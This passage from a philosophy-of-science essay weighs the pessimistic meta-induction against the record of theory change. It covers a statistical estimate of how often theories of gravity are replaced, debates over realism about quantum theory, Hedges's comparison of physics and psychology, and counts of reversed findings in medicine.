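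The chemist's case is convincing because the evidence for oxygen is direct. Norton's point has less force where the present evidence resembles evidence that has misled scientists before. Astronomers in 1850 had excellent evidence for Newton's law, and the later history is a fair reason to ask how much such evidence proves about places and conditions no one has tested. The charge that the antirealist's argument undermines itself also seems too quick. An antirealist can trust inductions about things people can observe, including scientists changing their minds, and still distrust inferences to things no one can observe.

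If the sciences differ too much to be counted together, one can count within a single field. Fahrbach describes this kind of pessimistic induction and an extension that Gerhard Schurz suggested to him, which projects the average lifetime of a field's theories. Ruhmkorff thinks that if the record supports pessimism at all, it does so through local inductions like these, and he uses medical research as his example.

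### A count for gravity

Gravity is a convenient example because physicists agree on what the accepted theory was and when it changed. The calculation below is only an illustration. It assumes that replacements happen at random, with the same chance every year.

Newton published his law in 1687, and general relativity replaced it in 1915. That is one replacement in the 339 years to 2026, or 0.29 per cent a year. To see how uncertain this is, let m be the number of replacements one would expect in 339 years. The chance of seeing none is e⁻ᵐ, and the chance of seeing exactly one is m e⁻ᵐ. The usual 95 per cent range leaves out values of m that would make the actual record very surprising:

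- If m is below 0.025, the chance of seeing even one replacement is less than 2.5 per cent.
- If m is above 5.57, the chance of seeing only one or none is less than 2.5 per cent.

Dividing both limits by 339 gives a range of about 0.007 to 1.6 per cent a year. The chance that physicists replace general relativity in the next century would then be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 80 per cent, which is as narrow a range as a single event allows.

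Other reasonable choices give different answers.

| What one counts | Replacements | Years | Rate (per cent a year) | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theories of gravity since 1687 | 1 | 339 | 0.29 | 0.007 to 1.6 |
| Theories of gravity since Aristotle, about 330 BC | 2 | 2,355 | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.31 |
| General relativity alone, since 1915 | 0 | 111 | 0 | 0 to 3.3 |
| All basic physics since 1687 | 4 | 339 | 1.2 | 0.32 to 3.0 |

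Starting the count with Aristotle, who thought that heavy bodies naturally move towards the centre of the universe, lowers the rate of replacement because his theory lasted so long. Hardly anyone was testing it for most of that time. If Descartes's vortices count as a separate theory of gravity, there were three replacements instead of two.

The last row counts caloric, the ether together with absolute time, Newton's gravity, and classical physics as a whole, which quantum mechanics replaced in the 1920s. Its rate is the highest in the table, but as in Lange's example, this is the chance that something in basic physics changes, not the chance that any particular theory is replaced.

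The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. At least 95 per cent of all scientific articles have appeared since 1915. If every article had been equally likely to overturn the accepted theory of gravity, the one replacement would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of coming by 1915. Either general relativity is harder to overturn than Newton's theory was, or the average article now does less to test the accepted theory. The second is certainly part of the explanation, because few of those articles are about gravity.

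The count also does not distinguish Newton's law, which engineers still use to plan space flights, from a theory like phlogiston, which chemists dropped completely. It leaves out the main reason physicists give for expecting another replacement, which is that general relativity and quantum mechanics are incompatible at very high energies. That conflict is better evidence about the future of general relativity than one replacement in 339 years.

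## Whether fundamental physics is revised more than other sciences

Determining whether fundamental physics is revised more than other sciences requires comparing their rates of replacement, but no one seems to have counted replaced frameworks in every field by the same rules. Philosophers have instead argued from examples and from the special difficulties of quantum theory, while a few researchers have measured something narrower, such as how often repeated studies agree.

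### What the world is made of

The British philosopher Mary Hesse held that scientists' accounts of what the world is ultimately made of change more than anything else in science. In the 1970s she defended a "principle of no privilege", according to which present theories are as open to radical change as past ones were. She thought scientists get steadily better at predicting and controlling events but show no sign of settling on a list of basic ingredients. Physicists have described light and matter first in terms of hard particles, then an ether, then quantum fields.

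The philosopher Alexander Pruss made a similar case in a 2010 blog post, *Scientific realism*, after reading an essay by Ernan McMullin. He argued that the pessimistic meta-induction works much better for fundamental physics than for other sciences. People have known for thousands of years that rain comes from clouds, that the seasons return in a cycle and that tigers eat deer. People leave these theories out when they count how many theories have failed, because they are so well confirmed that they now pass for common sense.

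Pruss also explains why such knowledge lasts. We can use the concept of a cell or a season while assuming little about what underlies it. "There is a fluid in the jar" stays true whether the fluid is continuous, made of atoms or something stranger. The concepts of force and particle are harder to keep because physicists use them to describe what exists at the most fundamental level.

A reader named Kenny objected in the comments that old fundamental theories usually turn out to be non-fundamental, not wrong. Pruss replied that both theories of matter current in Newton's time were wrong, since matter is neither continuous nor made of hard atoms. He also worried that Kenny's argument could defend any theory, even the Greek philosopher Thales's view that everything is water, since one could say Thales was right apart from some impurities. Kenny answered that classical mechanics is still the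 best theory for some purposes, while Thales's theory never is. Kenny's objection seems right for Newton's equations, but Pruss seems right that the theory of hard atoms was wrong.

Pruss's point about common sense also weakens his argument, because the successes of fundamental physics stop being counted as part of it in the same way. Atoms were once proposed as the ultimate constituents of matter. After physicists found electrons and nuclei inside them, scientists still accepted that atoms exist, as Pruss notes, but no longer considered them fundamental. Chemists now study them, and engineers use Newton's mechanics. If "fundamental physics" covers only claims that nothing more fundamental yet explains, its record will look bad even if physicists are as good at finding the truth as anyone else.

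Other sciences have also replaced major theories. Five of the twelve theories on Laudan's list come from medicine, biology, chemistry and geology, and geologists gave up the idea of fixed continents about forty years after physicists adopted quantum mechanics.

Still, philosophers who doubt scientific realism do tend to have physics in mind. Ward (1994), in *Realism Explanation and Truth in the Biological Sciences*, blames quantum physics, not biology, for encouraging antirealism. McMullin (2003), in *Van Fraassen's Unappreciated Realism*, points out that even van Fraassen seems to be a realist about large parts of natural science. Van Fraassen withholds belief only about things nobody could observe unaided, so he can believe in dinosaurs and continents. Pruss thinks this puts the line in the wrong place, since it allows belief in human egg cells, which are just visible to the naked eye,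 but not in sperm. He would rather draw the line between fundamental science and the rest of science.

### Keeping quantum theory separate

Carl Hoefer makes nearly the same distinction in his "tautological scientific realism", which accepts a part of science only if we cannot seriously imagine a discovery that would show it to be badly mistaken. According to French and Saatsi's summary, our knowledge of atoms and electronics passes this test, but quantum theory does not, because its interpretation is unsettled and physicists expect to replace it.

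The test depends heavily on what people can imagine. Lord Kelvin, who celebrated the ether in 1893, might well have said that he could not seriously imagine doing without it. Hoefer can reply that the evidence for atoms is far more varied than the evidence for the ether ever was. That is true, but then confidence in atoms rests on the variety of the evidence rather than on what we can imagine, and quantum theory has a great deal of varied evidence too.

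Saatsi presses this objection with the example of spin, the property that makes an electron act like a tiny magnet. Physicists can manipulate spin, and engineers in the field of spintronics build devices that depend on it. Hoefer gives the same kinds of reasons for believing in atoms. But physicists do not agree on what spin is. When a beam of silver atoms passes through an uneven magnetic field, it splits in two. In pilot-wave theory, an atom's starting position within the beam determines which half it joins. In the many-worlds interpretation, each atom goes both ways, in different branches.

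Saatsi's solution is to be a realist about progress. On this view, models of spin represent something real well enough to explain why the devices work, but physicists need not claim to know what spin is like. Saatsi (2019), in *What Is Theoretical Progress Of Science?*, adds that such progress differs from accumulating knowledge, which is how the philosopher Alexander Bird defines scientific progress. The position fits the history of physics well. It also gives up much of what most people want from realism, because claiming that the models get something right falls well short of specifying what that is.

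Others have looked for claims on which all interpretations of quantum mechanics agree. Cordero, in *Realism Despite Underdetermination*, describes this as confining the dispute to a "theoretical bubble" so that it doesn't threaten the rest of science. Craig Callender tested the idea on textbook examples and was disappointed. Everyone can accept that a water molecule is bent, but that claim is not distinctly quantum. Distinctly quantum claims, such as those about what happens inside a hydrogen atom or when a particle tunnels through a barrier, mostly differ between interpretations. Callender's result is still fairly good news for protecting chemistry, because chemists mainly need claims like the one about the water molecule's shape.

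### Whether the doubt spreads

The philosopher Florian Boge thinks that no such quarantine will hold. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Realism suits science only if science gives approximately true explanations.
2. If one science owes much of its success to another, then whether its explanations are true depends on whether the other's are.
3. Many sciences owe much of their success to physics, and physics owes much of its success to quantum physics.
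4. Quantum physics probably does not give approximately true explanations.
5. So realism probably does not suit science.

Boge supports the third step with examples. Physiologists' standard model of a nerve signal, from 1952, treats the nerve's membrane as an electrical circuit. Astronomers need quantum theory to explain why the Sun shines as brightly as it does, because without it they would expect the Sun's nuclei to repel one another too strongly to fuse in sufficient numbers. When a current flows through a metal strip in a magnetic field, a voltage appears across the strip, and its sign should show whether the moving charges are positive or negative. In some metals the sign indicates positive charges, although electrons are negative, and only the quantum theory of solids explains this. Boge admits that economics draws little on physics.

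The second step looks like the weak one. A science can rely on a result from quantum physics without relying on any account of what quantum physics describes. Chemists use this formula for the speed of a reaction at temperature T:

rate = A × e^(−E/RT),

where E is the energy the molecules need in order to react and R is a known constant. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius proposed it in 1889, and for decades chemists had to measure A for each reaction. In 1935 Henry Eyring used quantum theory to show that for simple reactions A is close to kT/h, where k is Boltzmann's constant and h is Planck's. At room temperature this is about 6 × 10¹² per second.

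Chemists therefore get the predicted size of A from quantum physics, as Boge says. But the formula worked for 46 years before Eyring explained A, and his explanation needs only the value of h and the spacing of energy levels. All the main interpretations of quantum mechanics supply these, so the explanation would hold whether there is one world or many. Boge could answer that a calculation explains nothing without an account of what is going on, but that seems too strict for chemistry. Chemists can explain why heating speeds up a reaction by saying that more molecules have the energy to react, without settling what a wavefunction is.

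### Why physics might be revised less

Physicists tend to describe the replacement of a theory as a mild change. The cosmologist Peebles (2024), in *The Physicists' Philosophy of Physics*, writes that unifications "demote well-tested fundamental physical theories to good approximations". By the 1930s, Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism had passed many tests in laboratories and telegraph cables, but it failed inside atoms. Peebles thinks it would be misleading to say that this failure refuted the theory. Maxwell's theory became a limiting case of quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and electrons, which in turn became a limiting case of part of the Standard Model. Any new theory has to reproduce the old one's predictions wherever they were accurate, and Carroll's argument about everyday life extends this expectation to theories not yet proposed.

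Physicists also make riskier predictions. The psychologist Meehl (1990) pointed out that a strong theory predicts a number, so a more precise experiment is more likely to expose an error in it. Weak theories predict only that one group will score higher than another, or that two things are correlated. Almost any two groups differ at least slightly, so a larger study is more likely to find some difference, which makes a weak theory easier to confirm.

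Meehl's contrast helps to explain why physics can seem both reliable and prone to revolutions. Part of its apparent instability may come from its higher standards. If Newton's theory had predicted only that the other planets make Mercury's orbit turn forwards, it would have passed the test. Astronomers found a fault because the theory predicted about 531 arcseconds a century and they measured about 574. In the social sciences, a prediction within 8 per cent of the measured value would usually be considered a success.

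### Hedges's comparison of physics and psychology

If physics is more reliable than other sciences, one might expect its experiments to agree better with one another. In 1987, Hedges, in *How Hard Is Hard Science, How Soft Is Soft Science?*, tested this with a statistic that physicists had used since the 1930s, called the *Birge ratio*. For k experiments that measure the same thing, it is

R = [(T₁ − T)²/S₁² + … + (Tₖ − T)²/Sₖ²] ÷ (k − 1),

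where T₁ to Tₖ are the results, S₁ to Sₖ are their stated errors and T is their weighted average. If the results differ only by chance, R should be about 1. A larger value means that they disagree by more than their stated errors allow.

Hedges took 13 sets of measurements of particle masses and lifetimes from a 1980 review. Each set included at least ten experiments. He compared them with 13 reviews from psychology and education, on subjects such as sex differences in spatial ability and the effects of school desegregation.

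| | Particle physics | Psychology and education |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of studies per review | 13.9 | 32.1 |
| Average Birge ratio, all studies | 2.11 | 2.09 |
| Share of studies then left out | 34% | 4% |
| Average Birge ratio after leaving them out | 1.43 | 1.32 |

In both fields, about half the reviews contained more disagreement than chance would explain. The physicists who compiled the 1980 review had left out a third of the experiments, some because their data were poor or preliminary and others because their results conflicted with the rest. Hedges concluded that results in physics are not strikingly more consistent than those in the social sciences. He did not choose his reviews at random and presented them as an illustration. He also found similar problems elsewhere in physical science. In a 1961 handbook of metals, 25 of the 64 values for how well elements conduct heat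 turned out to be wrong by more than 10 per cent, and one by 245 per cent.

This is a problem for the view that physicists make fewer mistakes. But the Birge ratio compares disagreements with stated errors, not with the size of the quantity measured. Suppose two physicists report 100.0 and 100.3, each with an error of 0.1, and two psychologists report 20 and 50, each with an error of 10. The ratio is 4.5 for both pairs, yet the physicists agree to within 0.3 per cent, while one psychologist's result is two and a half times the other's. Hedges showed that physicists are about as overconfident as psychologists, but physicists could still know their answers much more precisely.

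Agreement among published studies can also mislead if journals prefer positive results. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 published experiments. Ninety-seven per cent of the original studies had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36 per cent of the repetitions did. Hedges measured only agreement between experiments, which he distinguished from the way theories build on one another.

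### Reversed findings in medicine

Researchers have counted reversals most carefully in medicine. The table gives three of the best-known studies: John Ioannidis's (2005), Vinay Prasad and colleagues' *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), and Thierry Poynard and colleagues' *Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (2002).

| Study | What they checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Ioannidis | 34 retested results from highly cited papers | 41% contradicted, or at least twice too large |
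| Prasad | 363 tests of established practices, 2001 to 2010 | 40% reversed, 38% upheld, the rest unclear |
| Poynard | 474 conclusions about liver disease, 1945 to 1999 | 60% still held in 2000, 19% obsolete, 21% false |

Poynard's group estimated that half of all such conclusions last 45 years, a loss of about 1.5 per cent a year. The rate found earlier for replacements in basic physics since 1687 is similar, at 1.2 per cent a year, but only by coincidence, because the medical rate is for a single conclusion and the physics rate is for the whole of basic physics.

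Prasad's 40 per cent probably overstates how often established practices are useless, because doctors are more likely to test practices they already doubt. Ioannidis's figure has a different fault because, as Ruhmkorff points out, it depends on which study came first. If one trial finds that a drug lowers cholesterol by 65 per cent and the next finds 10 per cent, the first counts as refuted, but if the 10 per cent result had come first, it would have counted as confirmed.

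Almost none of these reversals replaced a framework. In 1993 researchers reported that vitamin E reduces the risk of heart disease, and in 2000 a more powerful study found no effect. Doctors changed their advice but kept their account of how blood circulates and how arteries become blocked. Ruhmkorff likewise argues that the medical figures do not undermine the germ theory of disease. Physics has reversed findings too. In 2011 physicists in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. The result never seriously threatened relativity, and within months they had traced it to faulty equipment, including a loose cable.

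Ruhmkorff thinks that pessimists should argue field by field. Medicine shows that a good argument of this kind needs to identify likely causes of past errors that can be checked for in new work. Ioannidis identified some in medical studies. Later research contradicted five of the six studies that had not assigned patients to treatments at random. The contradicted studies had a median of 624 patients, compared with 2,165 for the confirmed ones. A doctor can check a new study for these warning signs, so the past failures help in judging it. The failures are not evidence against later, larger studies, which do not share the same faults.

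A pessimist about physics would have to do something similar. The best candidates for warning signs in the history of physics are applying a law far outside its tested range, as with Newton's law of gravitation near the Sun, and believing in a picture that the predictions do not require, as with the rigid ether. Both signs are present in parts of physics today, such as claims about the first instant of the universe, but not in predictions of the spectrum of hydrogen.

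### Scientists' opinions and near-unanimous agreement

Surveys suggest that most natural scientists, including physicists, are realists. James Beebe and Finnur Dellsén (2020) questioned nearly 1,800 researchers in seven sciences and in the history and philosophy of science. Natural scientists gave more realist answers than social scientists or historians and philosophers of science did. People who accepted the pessimistic induction were no more likely than others to be antirealists, which is surprising if the induction is supposed to be a main reason for antirealism. Those who accept it may see no conflict between expecting theories to change and thinking that the changes bring science closer to the truth.

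Céline Henne and colleagues (2024) asked 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of physics whether, for example, electrons exist and general relativity is true. The physicists leaned towards realism, slightly more than the philosophers did. The physicists fell into five groups: three held some version of realism, one treated theories as tools for prediction, and one seemed undecided or inconsistent. Physicists' belief in current theories doesn't establish that those theories will last, since a survey in 1890 would have found great confidence in the ether.

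Peter Vickers argues that strong enough agreement can nevertheless be good evidence. In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), he proposes that a claim will last as long as science does if at least 95 per cent of the relevant scientists would call it a fact and their community is large, international and diverse. He says that scientists have never overturned a claim that met this standard. The old view that continents do not move is not a counterexample, because geologists outside North America were never close to unanimous about it.

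Mirror symmetry looks like a harder case for Vickers, because nearly all physicists took it for granted before 1956, and by then they were a large, international group. Vickers could reply that taking something for granted is different from judging it to be an established fact, especially when no one had tested it for the weak force. The requirement of a large and diverse community also rules out most science before the twentieth century, including the physics of 1880. That is reasonable in itself, but it leaves a fairly short record on which to base a claim about the whole future of science.

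Vickers treats fundamental physics separately because he thinks different theories are especially likely to fit the same evidence there, as Sommerfeld's and Dirac's did for hydrogen. Physicists would surely agree almost unanimously that electrons exist and have spin, but they are far from agreeing on an interpretation of quantum mechanics. So by Vickers's standard, some claims in fundamental physics are about as safe as anything in biology, while others are nowhere near safe.

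### What exists and what happens

The French physicist Pierre Duhem had already made this distinction in 1906. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that one part of a physical theory classifies experimental laws and another tries to explain them by a hidden reality. When physicists replace the theory, they keep at least some of the first part and discard the second. Duhem was too pessimistic about the second part, since it included atoms, which physicists have kept. But his distinction shows why the two sides can draw opposite conclusions from the same history.

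Fundamental physics can be the science that changes most when measured by its claims about what exists, and among those that change least when measured by its predictions within a tested range. Hesse, Pruss and Hoefer are mainly concerned with the first measure, and Peebles with the second. Newton's theory of gravity did badly on the first, because physicists no longer believe in absolute time or in a force that acts at a distance, but it did extremely well on the second. In the vitamin E study, researchers' beliefs about what exists survived, but their prediction that the vitamin would protect patients failed in the very conditions for which they had made it.

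Gyenis (2025), in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*, argues that the history of physics supports an optimistic induction alongside the pessimistic one. He argues that when a theory gives two situations different observable descriptions, the theory that replaces it does too. The later theory may also distinguish situations that the earlier one did not. For example, general relativity predicts that a clock runs faster on a mountain than at sea level, while Newton's theory predicts no difference. Gyenis expects future physicists to keep the distinctions that present theories draw and to add new ones. They could do that and still conclude that space, time or electrons are not what physicists now take them to be.
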